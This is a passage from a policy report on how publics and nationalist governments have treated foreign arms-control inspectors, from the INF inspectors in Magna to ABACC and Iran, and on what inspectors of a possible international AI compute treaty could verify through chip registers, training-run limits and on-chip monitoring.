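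A slightly earlier experiment measured how far opinion could move. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and Nuclear Ban Treaty*, surveyed 1,219 Americans about the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a 2017 agreement that bans the weapons outright and that the United States opposes. They showed some respondents one of three official arguments against joining, showed others a message about the views of a social group, and gave a control group no message. In the control group, about 72 percent of women and 58 percent of men supported joining. Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis and confirmed the main results:

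- An argument that the treaty was weakly verified and enforced cut support by 19.1 points.
- An argument that the country needed nuclear weapons for protection against other nuclear powers cut it by 17.0 points.
- The message about a social group cut it by 10.4 points.
- An argument that the ban would undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty cut it by 8.4 points, though the margin of error was about as large as the effect.

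Republicans responded most to the argument about protection, and Democrats to the one about weak verification, which faulted the treaty for too little inspection. The messages changed people's views of the treaty but had little effect on their broader opposition to nuclear weapons. Respondents also heard only the arguments against the treaty, which supporters would have answered in a real debate. In a companion study in Japan, about 75 percent still wanted their country to join after considering a negative scenario, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *75% of Japan's public backs TPNW, in poll by U.S. researchers*. Opinion there rests on the experience of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and is probably harder to change.

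*Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (Good Authority, 2020) describes an experiment by political scientists Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks on how a leader's reputation affects public reactions to peacemaking. In spring 2017 they asked 1,200 American adults to read about an imaginary president in 2027 and a dispute with China in the Arctic. They randomly described the president as a hawk or a dove and as a Democrat or a Republican. Half the respondents then read that the president withdrew troops and cancelled exercises, and half that nothing changed. The withdrawal raised disapproval by 35.4 points for a dove and 12 for a hawk. When China responded with friendship, respondents rewarded the hawk but still penalised the dove.

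This supports part of Kreps and colleagues' theory, because voters also seem to find a concession more reassuring when a hawk makes it. But the hypothetical president signed no treaty and admitted no inspectors. A follow-up survey of 1,455 people in 2019 found that Americans disapproved more of reconciliation when the foreign leader was a hawk, because they did not expect the other country to keep its word.

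Graham's thesis partly contradicts all of this. He found no evidence that opinions spread from elites to the public, and concluded that ordinary people respond to events reported in the news. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Graham tracked national opinion over decades when nuclear weapons were often in the headlines, while the experiments measured how people respond to a single message about an unfamiliar treaty. *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders, 2016) also cautions that experiments on one issue can hide how much the effect of such messages varies between issues.

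That caution applies strongly to inspectors, because none of these experiments tested how people react to foreign inspectors in their own country, and no other published experiment seems to have done so. The 19 points from the nuclear ban study are therefore not a sound estimate of how far a campaign against inspectors could move opinion.

### Town meetings and missile shelters

In the early 1980s, defenders of local control often worked in favour of arms limits. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms researcher, proposed a freeze in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. That November, voters in western Massachusetts backed a freeze in 59 of the 62 towns where it was on the ballot, including many that voted for Ronald Reagan the same day. On 2 March 1982, about 160 Vermont towns approved a freeze at their annual meetings, where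 residents vote on matters such as school budgets and roads. Most of the states that voted on a freeze that year also approved it, though Arizona rejected it.

The freeze campaign accepted inspection from the start. California's measure called for a freeze that both sides could verify, which would have meant Soviet checks on American plants. But the votes were only advisory, and no town had to give up anything or expected an inspector to visit. The House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected one that autumn. The advisory votes show that people attached to local self-government could use it to demand a treaty, but they are weak evidence of how those people would treat its inspectors.

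The federal government asked much more of Utah and Nevada. In September 1979 President Carter decided to base 200 MX missiles, a new long-range weapon, in the desert valleys of the two states. The Air Force would move each missile among 23 shelters, 4,600 in all, so that the Soviets could not tell which ones to attack. The plan depended on SALT II to limit the number of Soviet warheads, and the designers included openings in the shelter roofs so that Soviet satellites could count the missiles.

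Ranchers worried about grazing land and water, as many opponents of data centres worry about water now. The Western Shoshone, a Native American people, claimed much of the Nevada land. Others feared the shelters would make the region the first target in a war. In May 1981 the leaders of the Mormon Church, the most influential institution in Utah, condemned the arms race and said one part of the country would bear an unfair share of the danger. Paul Laxalt, a Nevada Republican and one of Reagan's closest friends in the Senate, also opposed the plan.

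Reagan cancelled the MX missile shelters in October 1981, partly because of local opposition and partly because his defence secretary doubted that they would survive a larger Soviet attack. The Air Force later put 50 of the missiles in existing silos in Wyoming. Local people had helped to stop the project, but their quarrel was with Washington, and the prospect of Soviet satellites looking into the shelters had little to do with it. Some opponents were hawks who wanted the missiles somewhere else.

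Local opposition has also delayed compliance with a treaty. The Army planned to burn the weapons that the Chemical Weapons Convention required it to destroy. Residents near the Blue Grass Army Depot in Kentucky wanted the weapons gone but feared toxic smoke, and they fought the incinerator for years, until Congress paid for another method. International inspectors were not the issue. Technical problems added to the delay, and workers there destroyed the last of the weapons in July 2023, sixteen years after the Convention's original deadline.

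### Soviet neighbours in Utah

The INF Treaty brought foreign inspectors to Magna, a mining town near Salt Lake City, so its residents had direct experience of them. Before the inspectors arrived, Time reported that the town of 17,000 was "unfazed." In March 1988 a West German television crew came to interview residents. In *Magna on West German TV*, a piece in the local paper, Allen (1988) recalled telling the crew that there was no reason to worry and that the two sides could learn about each other's culture.

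The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that 70 Soviet inspectors took up posts that July at six sites in Utah, California, Arizona and Colorado, 22 of them at the Magna plant. Deseret News' *Utah Welcomes Soviet Inspectors* quoted the state's public safety commissioner saying that Utah was "very proud" to take part. The inspectors moved into apartments in Salt Lake City while the government built housing near the plant. Robyn Levesque, who led the parents' association at a Magna school, wanted them to visit classrooms so children would understand "that Russians are people too". Two days after arriving, some of the inspectors watched an Independence Day parade in a nearby town. The Utah State Historical Society's *United States On-Site Inspection Agency Records, 1988-1992* describes their invitations to many educational, civic and social events over the following years.

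Much of this evidence comes from officials and volunteers who organised the welcome, and reporters may have paid less attention to residents who stayed at home. But the press was looking for local opposition to the inspectors and would probably have covered a serious campaign against them. The same state had helped to defeat the MX shelters only seven years earlier. The shelters would have taken land and water and might have drawn a nuclear attack, while the inspectors needed a few apartments and watched the gate of a plant that already worked for the Pentagon.

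The inspectors never had the right to enter homes or ordinary businesses in Magna, so the town did not face the kind of visit that opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention later warned about. Its experience is most relevant to an AI treaty under which inspectors would watch a few large data centres whose owners had consented. According to Desert Fog's *Russian Inspection Station*, the inspectors stayed on under START I and left in 2001.

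## How have nationalist governments outside the United States treated inspectors?

Nationalist governments outside the United States have more often objected to unequal rules than to foreign inspectors as such. American sovereigntists such as Helms and Rabkin disliked outside authority even when it applied to everyone equally. Officials in New Delhi and Brasília complained that treaties bound their countries but not stronger ones. When Brazil and Argentina accepted mutual duties, Brazil let Argentine inspectors onto a naval base with at most two hours' delay at the gate.

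### France and India

President Charles de Gaulle refused to sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974. France also stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, though it said it would behave as if it had signed. That treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states and requires every other member to forgo nuclear weapons and admit IAEA inspectors.

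Neither the 1963 test ban nor the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) would have forced France to admit inspectors. The test ban provided for none, and France had tested early enough to be one of the five countries the NPT exempted from inspection. France already admitted inspectors to its civil nuclear plants from Euratom, the European atomic energy community it had helped to found. De Gaulle objected that the superpowers had written the rules after building their own arsenals. France joined the NPT in 1992. In 1998, after about 200 nuclear tests, it ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which does provide for on-site inspections.

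India had called for a halt to nuclear testing as early as 1954, but in 1996 it blocked agreement on the test ban treaty in Geneva. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the UN General Assembly that India would not sign this "unequal" treaty, "not now, nor later". India wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a fixed date. Without that, it argued, countries that had already tested could keep their weapons and improve them by computer simulation. India also resented a clause that prevented the treaty from taking effect unless India ratified it.

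In September 1996, the same month it rejected the test ban, India ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which imposes the same ban on every member. The following year it declared a stock of mustard gas that it had previously denied having, and international inspectors watched it destroy the stock. India's different responses to the two treaties support its claim that it objected to inequality. But mustard gas was much easier to give up than the bomb. India also wanted to keep the option of testing, which it used in May 1998, so it might have refused even an equal test ban.

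### Argentina and Brazil let the neighbour in first

*The So-Called Proliferator That Wasn't* (Carasales 1999) gives an Argentine ambassador's account of why his country kept inspectors out for decades. Argentina had once been among the richest countries in the world, and its scientists had won three Nobel Prizes, so Argentines thought it natural to master nuclear technology. "It did not seem right that foreigners should come to check" what they had achieved by themselves.

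Argentina admitted IAEA inspectors to plants built with foreign help but refused them at plants it built alone, partly to protect trade secrets. Its officials used this policy to bargain when a foreign government hesitated to sell equipment. They told the government it could either approve the sale and have the IAEA inspect the result, or Argentina would build the same thing without inspectors. Carasales says this often worked.

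Carasales also admits that Argentina would have felt obliged to explode a nuclear device if Brazil had done so, a motive that no official stated. Brazil had the same worry about Argentina, and its former president José Sarney confirmed in 2005 that the Brazilian military had once sought a bomb, according to Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test*. Carasales insists that Argentina never sought one. But he was defending a policy he had represented abroad, and critics point to the naval officers who ran Argentina's atomic energy commission and to the air force's work on a medium-range missile.

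The two countries opened up to each other in stages:

1. In 1980 their military presidents signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation, which had few practical results.
2. In 1985 the new civilian presidents, Raúl Alfonsín and Sarney, issued a joint declaration on nuclear policy. Exchanges of scientists and state visits followed.
3. In 1987 and 1988 each government showed the other its uranium enrichment plant, the most sensitive site it had. Enrichment can produce fuel for reactors or, if taken further, material for bombs.
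4. In July 1991 their successors, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, signed a treaty creating the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).
5. In December 1991 both countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed a further agreement that opened all their nuclear material to international inspection. It took effect in 1994.

In *Afternoon Session*, Marzo, a Brazilian officer of ABACC, told an Israeli audience in the mid-1990s that the agency had about 70 part-time inspectors, half from Brazil and half from Argentina. Brazilians inspected Argentina and Argentines inspected Brazil, usually in pairs made up of an expert in accounting for nuclear material and someone who knew that type of plant. Laboratories in one country analysed samples from the other. The top job alternated between a Brazilian and an Argentine every year.

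Inspections included military sites. From 1995 inspectors could arrive unannounced at an enrichment plant on a Brazilian navy base, and the operator could delay them for no more than two hours. An Argentine colleague planned these visits and did not tell Marzo the date, because Marzo was Brazilian. When one operator refused to give inspectors information, the complaint went through the foreign minister to the country's president, and ABACC got an answer within a week. Marzo thought the IAEA would have taken far longer, since its board might not meet for three months. He worked for ABACC and was praising it, but his account of the refusal shows how much the agency depended on two presidents who wanted it to work.

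Mutual inspection made the IAEA easier for Brazil and Argentina to accept because each had already opened its plants to the country it most wanted to keep secrets from. In return, each could see what the other was doing. IAEA inspectors then worked alongside an agency that the two countries owned, an arrangement that *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers* (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, 2012) describes as a system of joint inspections. The Loop's *A plea from South America for diverse perspectives on nuclear politics* calls the model "neighbour-inspects-neighbour" and suggests that other rivals could use it.

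Marzo recalled that in 1990 the technicians designed a purely bilateral system and then had to rewrite it to fit the IAEA's rules. Carasales explains that other countries would not have trusted two neighbours to check each other, because the two might have colluded.

ABACC explains how Argentina and Brazil accepted inspection better than it explains why they did. Carasales lists nine reasons for Argentina's change of policy and ranks Menem's decision to align with the United States first. The economy was also in trouble, and the armed forces had lost much of their influence after the defeat in the Falklands. A government that wanted good relations with Washington would probably have accepted IAEA inspectors in some form, but mutual inspection let Menem and Collor present the IAEA's role as an extension of their own arrangement.

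### What Brazil kept covered

Brazil joined the NPT in 1998, and by 2004 it was in a dispute with the IAEA over a new enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. The plant used centrifuges designed by the Brazilian navy. These machines spin fast to separate out the lighter uranium useful for fuel and bombs. In April 2004, inspectors could not see many of the machines' components.

The foreign ministry replied in a statement printed in Agência Brasil's *Foreign ministry releases note uranium plant and refutes comparison rogue states* (2004). The ministry said that Brazil accepted effective control of its nuclear material but wanted to protect its technological secrets, and that ABACC had already approved the procedures Brazil proposed. It called comparisons with countries caught running secret programmes unacceptable and reminded the nuclear powers of their own duty to disarm.

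By October the IAEA had stopped asking for "total and unrestricted access", according to the Brazilian official quoted by the Arms Control Association. Inspectors could see the pipes and valves, while panels hid the rest. Arms Control Today's *Brazil IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reported that the agency accepted a deal after this visit. Squassoni and Fite add that Brazil could cover the centrifuges' bearings in the first part of the plant but would have to redesign the casings for later parts. They also say the IAEA would add monitoring where uranium gas entered and left the machines.

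This was an example of managed access. Inspectors needed to know whether anyone was diverting uranium or enriching it beyond the declared level of about 5 percent. They could largely determine this by measuring the gas and viewing the pipework, without learning how the bearings worked. Sceptics suspected that Brazil was hiding the foreign origin of its design, which the panels could have concealed equally well. Squassoni and Fite found no reason to doubt Brazil's basic commitment to remaining free of nuclear weapons.

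Brazil was firmer about the Additional Protocol, which would let the IAEA visit some places with no nuclear material. Its ambassador in Washington said in 2004 that the government was studying one, according to *Brazil May Permit Broader Inspections* in Arms Control Today, but Brazil did not sign. Squassoni and Fite trace the refusal to Brazil's expectation, when it joined the NPT, that it would face no further inspection duties. Brazil saw the new demands as a change to the terms it had accepted. A Brazilian diplomat also argued that an open democracy with a good record did not need the extra checks.

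Officials said that any protocol Brazil signed would include a national security exclusion like the American one. Critics of the American exemptions had feared that other countries would copy them. Brazil also had little to lose by refusing to sign. Nuclear Engineering International noted that the main exporting countries had recognised ABACC's mutual inspections as an extra assurance, so ABACC helped Brazil to decline the protocol as well as to accept ordinary IAEA inspections.

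### Iran closes the door in stages

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003, after opponents of the government exposed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Its parliament later passed a law to end cooperation under the protocol if the IAEA reported the country to the UN Security Council, which the IAEA did in 2006. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, in return for sanctions relief, Iran applied the protocol again and went further than Brazil ever had by letting inspectors monitor its centrifuge workshops. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018.

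In December 2020, days after the assassination of the scientist who had led Iran's nuclear weapons research, parliament ordered the government to stop applying the Additional Protocol unless sanctions ended within two months. President Hassan Rouhani opposed the law but carried it out, and ordinary inspections continued.

Iran passed a stricter law after the war of June 2025. The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June, Israel attacked the next day, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Three days later, Iran's parliament voted without opposition to suspend cooperation with the agency. The law required the Supreme National Security Council to approve every inspection. Iranian officials accused the agency of giving the attackers a pretext. Some inspections resumed, but not at the bombed sites, so the IAEA could no longer confirm where Iran's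 most highly enriched uranium was. A new agreement on access collapsed in November, after European governments brought back UN sanctions. *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!*, published by the German research institute SWP, reports that the conflict weighed heavily on the 2026 conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members.

Iran imposed each of these restrictions after outside pressure, which suggests that coercion hardened its position. But Iran had also concealed nuclear work, so it may have used the pressure as an excuse to limit inspections. Sanctions also helped bring Iran to the 2015 agreement, so coercion sometimes helped inspectors gain access, but it did not preserve that access once Iran stopped receiving what it had been promised.

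### The search of the *Yinhe*

In the summer of 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying two chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. One was thiodiglycol, which is used in ink and can be made into mustard gas. China denied the accusation. American warships followed the ship, and Gulf states would not let it dock, so it waited at sea for weeks. China finally agreed to let Saudi officials, advised by American experts, search it in the Saudi port of Dammam. They found neither chemical. The United States said it had acted in good faith on reliable intelligence and refused to apologise.

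Chinese writers still cite the *Yinhe* episode as an example of American bullying. It is harder to tell how much it changed China's view of inspections, because China was already suspicious of them. When China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, six months before the accusation, it warned other members not to abuse challenge inspections to harm a country's unrelated security interests. The accusation then gave China an example of such abuse. In the test ban talks that followed, China resisted letting a country's own intelligence trigger an inspection. The rule that 30 of 51 governments must vote for an inspection was a compromise with the United States.

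China had other reasons for this position, including a small arsenal that it wanted to conceal and fewer satellites than the Americans. The resentment also did not stop it from ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and admitting inspectors to its chemical plants. In some ways the *Yinhe* case supports formal inspection, because the Convention would have given China two protections it lacked in 1993. An international team would have done the search, and the executive council could have considered whether the accuser had abused its rights and should pay.

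### Nationalists with and without an enemy

Political scientist Jacques Hymans offers a theory of why some nationalists are harder to deal with than others. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, he argues that leaders decide whether to build a bomb according to their idea of what the nation is. The book's theory chapter, *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices*, sorts leaders by whether they see the nation as naturally opposed to a particular rival and whether they see it as that rival's equal. Nationalists see it as an equal. "Oppositional" nationalists also define the nation against an enemy, while "sportsmanlike" nationalists compete without seeing the other side as wholly alien. "Subaltern" leaders think their country ranks below the rival.

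| Leader's idea of the nation | Typical emotion | Wants the bomb? | Resists the non-proliferation system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppositional nationalist | Fear and pride | Likely | Likely |
| Sportsmanlike nationalist | Pride | Unlikely | Likely |
| Oppositional subaltern | Fear | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Sportsmanlike subaltern | Neither | Unlikely | Unlikely |

In this theory, leaders are likely to want the bomb only when they feel both fear and pride, but pride alone is enough to make them resist nuclear treaties and inspectors. Sportsmanlike nationalists resist because they dislike the division of the world into nuclear haves and have-nots, and they could probably accept rules that applied to everyone. Heavy-handed pressure makes them more stubborn. Oppositional nationalists resist mainly to keep the option of building a bomb, so equal treatment would not remove their objection.

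Argentina is Hymans's main example of the sportsmanlike type. *Argentina's nuclear ambition*, another chapter of the book, argues that almost nobody in Argentine politics wanted a bomb, and that foreign pressure before the 1990s mostly made Argentines more determined to develop the technology others were denying them. The book's *Conclusion* identifies only five clear oppositional nationalists among the dozens of leaders in the study. Two of them, Pierre Mendès France and Atal Behari Vajpayee, made the decisions that led to the French and Indian arsenals.

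Hymans's theory is less useful for predicting decisions about inspectors. He says ordinary politics and calculations of cost probably explain these smaller choices better than they explain decisions about building the bomb. Argentina's pride accounts for its long refusal of inspections, but it accepted them after Menem decided to side with Washington. Elsewhere in Latin America, some leaders who seem to fit the oppositional type argued against nuclear weapons.

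### Do populists weaken the system?

Oliver Meier and Maren Vieluf draw on Hymans's work to examine Donald Trump, Boris Johnson, Narendra Modi and Vladimir Putin. They argue that such leaders talk loosely about nuclear weapons, take risks against expert advice and neglect alliances and international institutions. They conclude that nobody can assume nuclear weapons are safe in some countries' hands and not in others'. *Is nationalist populism creating new nuclear dangers?* (Alvira, 2022) summarises their argument and four replies.

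Hymans replied that Meier and Vieluf give the older nuclear establishments too much credit, because those establishments had made the Cold War longer and more dangerous than it needed to be. But he also thought Meier and Vieluf understated the danger from populists. A populist might care less about a nuclear attack on regions that vote for the opposition, or might demand political concessions before responding to a threat. Officials who tried to restrain such a leader could also make deterrence less stable.

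Rajeswari Rajagopalan, another of the respondents, doubted that populists' rhetoric had changed much policy, and noted that Modi's remarks had not altered India's nuclear doctrine. Michael Cohen asked how anyone could tell the effects of populism from ordinary errors of judgement. *Effects of Populism on the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Solingen, 2026), a proposal for a conference paper, links populism to both growing arsenals and new countries' interest in nuclear weapons, but gives no evidence for the link.

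The four leaders' records on inspectors differ. Putin suspended New START, and with it Russia's duty to admit American inspectors, and Trump let the treaty lapse while complaining of Russian violations. Modi's government brought a limited Additional Protocol with the IAEA into force in 2014. Johnson's government took Britain out of Euratom but replaced its checks with new IAEA agreements that the previous government had negotiated. Britain left largely because ministers objected to the European Court's authority over Euratom, and they did not object to inspectors who answered to a different body. Rabkin draws a similar distinction between reporting on a country and ruling it.

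### What separates acceptance from refusal

| Decision | Equal duties? | Who would inspect | Outside pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and the NPT, 1968 | No, but France would have been exempt | Nobody, by obligation | Slight | Stayed out until 1992 |
| India and the test ban, 1996 | Same ban, but others had already tested | An international team | Strong diplomacy | Refused |
| India and chemical weapons, 1996 | Yes | An international body | Slight | Accepted |
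| Argentina and Brazil, 1991 | Yes, between the two | Each other, then the IAEA as well | Limits on technology sales | Accepted |
| Brazil and the Additional Protocol | No, nuclear powers could exempt sites | The IAEA | Moderate diplomacy | Refused |
| China and the *Yinhe*, 1993 | No | Saudi officials with American advisers | Naval shadowing | Accepted once, with lasting resentment |
| Iran and the IAEA, 2025 | No | The IAEA | Sanctions and bombing | Restricted |

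Whether a treaty imposed equal duties best separates the governments that accepted inspectors from those that resisted them. India had the same obligations as other members under the chemical weapons treaty. Argentina and Brazil had equal duties too, but they could also inspect each other's nuclear plants, which is more valuable. Seeing inside Brazil's plants gave Argentina a reason to accept Brazilian inspectors, and each government risked losing access to the other's plants if it expelled the other's inspectors.

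The inspectors' nationality mattered less than American debates would suggest. Brazil accepted inspectors from Argentina, its historic rival, but restricted the neutral International Atomic Energy Agency. Saudi Arabia formally carried out the search of the Chinese ship *Yinhe*, but that did not make the search acceptable to China, which knew the United States had demanded it. Governments seem to care more about who can order an inspection and whether they can order one in return.

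Status mattered too. Carnegie Endowment (2016) links Brazil's and Argentina's relaxed attitude to proliferation partly to a sense that the nuclear order was unjust, along with their safe neighbourhood and their need for technology. India became more willing to admit the IAEA after the United States and other suppliers agreed in 2008 to trade with it outside the NPT. It then opened 14 reactors of its choosing to inspection. What looks like a concern for status may also be self-interest, since India kept its weapons programme out of the inspectors' reach.

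Seven decisions cannot show which of these conditions matters most. These cases are well known because their outcomes were striking, while most NPT members admit inspectors without public dispute, and the nationalist governments among them rarely attract a case study. The favourable conditions also tend to occur together, since countries that offer equal terms seldom send warships. The most useful comparisons are of one country in two situations, such as India in September 1996, but even there the weapons at stake differed.

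ABACC also had unusually good conditions. Carasales describes the relationship between Argentina and Brazil as competitive but not hostile, and both had new civilian governments that wanted closer trade. India and Pakistan have fought several wars and define themselves against each other much more sharply than Argentina and Brazil did. They have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack those sites, but neither has let the other's inspectors in to check.

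## What would a pause or compute treaty ask inspectors to see?

A compute treaty would require inspectors to find out how computer chips have been used. Argentine and Brazilian inspectors can measure the uranium in a plant, and the INF inspectors could count missiles. But someone who walks through a data centre can count the AI chips and still learn little about how the owner uses them, because a chip looks the same whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one.

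*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) points out that writers on AI tend to mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that civilian nuclear material inside a country stays civilian. Under arms control treaties, governments check whether their rivals are complying. A compute treaty would need some of each, since governments would sign it but private companies own most of the chips.

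### Why count chips?

Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. They measure this arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step such as multiplying two numbers. Models trained with more operations have generally been more capable. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so most proposals regulate the number of operations used to train it instead of its capabilities.

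Training also takes electricity, data and skilled people, but these are harder to track than chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that electricity has many other uses and that data and algorithms take up very little space. AI chips are specialised and expensive, and few companies can make them. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. China is building its own supply chain, so the chips may become harder to track.

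NIPP (2026), the conservative institute where Schneider works, calls this approach a category error, arguing that AI is a general-purpose capability and that arms control's "count-and-cap" logic does not suit a competition over industrial inputs. The objection is partly right, because a count of chips does not show danger as a count of missiles does. But the Chemical Weapons Convention already tracks industrial chemicals with mostly peaceful uses. The bigger difference between chemicals and chips is that an inspector can identify a banned chemical from a sample, while chips leave nothing comparable to test.

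### How many chips, for how many days?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that opposes building superintelligence under present conditions, has published the text of a possible treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would stop anyone from building it. Their main limits apply to the total operations in a training run:

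- Above 10²⁴ operations (a trillion trillion), governments would ban the run.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would need approval in advance, and inspectors would monitor the run.
- Below 10²², the developer could go ahead without telling anyone.

The ban would be strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further.

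The draft measures chips against the H100, a processor made by Nvidia. One H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision that training can use, and Scher and colleagues assume that a developer would get half of that in practice. Sixteen of them, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would manage:

16 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a day

They would reach 10²² in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. The draft therefore lets people keep up to 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. The same arithmetic gives these times for larger clusters, if they lose no efficiency as they grow:

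| Number of H100s | 10²² operations | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days |

(The last column is the level that Belfield described in 2024 as the emerging standard for extra government scrutiny.)

The hardest case is a secret cluster of about 1,000 chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about one with 1,000, which could finish a banned training run in 12 days.

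Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. The draft cites an estimate that the number needed falls threefold each year. If that continued for four years, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would need about 1.2 × 10²², and 16 unmonitored chips could train it in nine days. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes training much more efficient. Baker and colleagues doubt that a limit on a fixed number of operations can work indefinitely, and would use the time it provides to prepare defences. If efficiency keeps improving at this rate, inspectors can't be confined to a few large sites and will have to enter smaller premises every year. Stopping the improvement would require governments to supervise what researchers work on.

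### What could each method show?

According to Baker and colleagues, verifiers must check that the large uses of chips a company declares are genuine and within the rules. Verifiers must also check that the company has no undeclared uses, whether at a known data centre or a hidden one.

**Chip registers.** The draft agreement would give each government 120 days to list the location, type and quantity of the chips in every cluster above the 16-chip limit, with serial numbers where available. Each government would update its list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory. A register needs little new technology and shows who holds which chips, but it doesn't show what they are computing, and it misses any that a government hides. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart,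 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because a developer could spread one training run over many sites.

**Data centre declarations.** Operators would report their large computing jobs, and verifiers would check whether those jobs accounted for the chips' running time. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 280,000 chip-hours on H100s. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, so the operator would have to account for more than 96 percent of them to rule out a banned run of that size. With 100,000 chips, the figure rises to 99.6 percent. Operators could start reporting now. Checking the reports is harder, because verifiers would have to repeat a sample of the jobs on a separate cluster that both governments trusted, and engineers still have to work out how to build one.

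Intelligence agencies already use satellites to spot large buildings and their power supplies, and they intercept messages, recruit sources and study purchases, all without the other country's permission. This is the best available way to look for hidden sites, but outside observers can rarely tell AI training from other heavy computing. A government may also be unable to show its evidence to anyone else.

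**On-chip monitoring.** Security features inside a chip could record its work and sign the record with a secret key. Related technology could run an agreed test on a company's model without showing the model to the inspectors or the test to the company. In principle, on-chip monitoring reveals more than any other method. But the company holds the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could forge the records. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that features able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years to develop, with weaker versions available in months.

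**Network and power monitoring.** Devices on the cables between chips could compare the traffic with what the company declared, and power meters could estimate how hard the chips were working. Engineers could add some of these to existing data centres, but nobody has yet tested them against a determined state. A cruder option, which may be ready sooner, relies on the fact that training usually requires chips to exchange far more data than answering questions does. Scher and Thiergart suggest linking chips in groups of, say, 128 and allowing only a slow connection between groups. The chips could then serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not any code.

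Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and check that nothing has been removed. They could start immediately, but counting chips does not show what the chips compute. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often make up for verification devices that are not yet ready. A treaty signed soon would therefore send more foreign inspectors into more buildings than one signed after the devices worked.

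**Staff interviews.** Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. American and Chinese officials would track where researchers worked and interview them, and a researcher's own government could supervise the interview. The draft also protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum. Governments could start interviews quickly, and the interviews might expose a secret project that no sensor would find. But they depend on people telling the truth, and a cheating state could choose its staff for loyalty and threaten their families. The research ban also raises a free-speech question that American courts have never settled, because the government dropped a 1979 case over a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb before the Supreme Court could hear it.

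Martin and Kelly (2026) write in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can limit the development of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. That is probably true in the long run, since Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified. But they also expected that cheaters could get around the hardware methods until engineers made substantial progress, and most methods available today depend on people.

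### Can proof of compliance give too much away?

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. Daley applies their argument to AI. A government will limit its own weapons only if it can verify that its rival is doing the same. If one government needs more access than the other can safely allow, they will not sign, even if both would gain from restraint. The problem is worst when outside monitoring is not enough and inspectors have to enter sites where banned and permitted work happen side by side. American intelligence agencies weighed this tradeoff when they cut back "anytime, anywhere" inspections in 1987.

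Vaynman and fellow political scientist Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise from above. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or germ weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. Daley places AI data centres between the two. They are big and use a lot of power, but the same chips may serve customers, scientists and the military. An inspector checking for a large training run could learn how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading company organises its research.

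Daley thinks new technology could make the problem worse, even if it lets governments learn more without going inside. AI systems that can spot a banned run can also draw conclusions from data that looks harmless. Even a series of yes-or-no compliance reports may reveal the timing of a company's experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and hiring records. A rival government can also store the data and study it later with better AI. A government that expects this will release less, leaving its rival less certain that it is complying.

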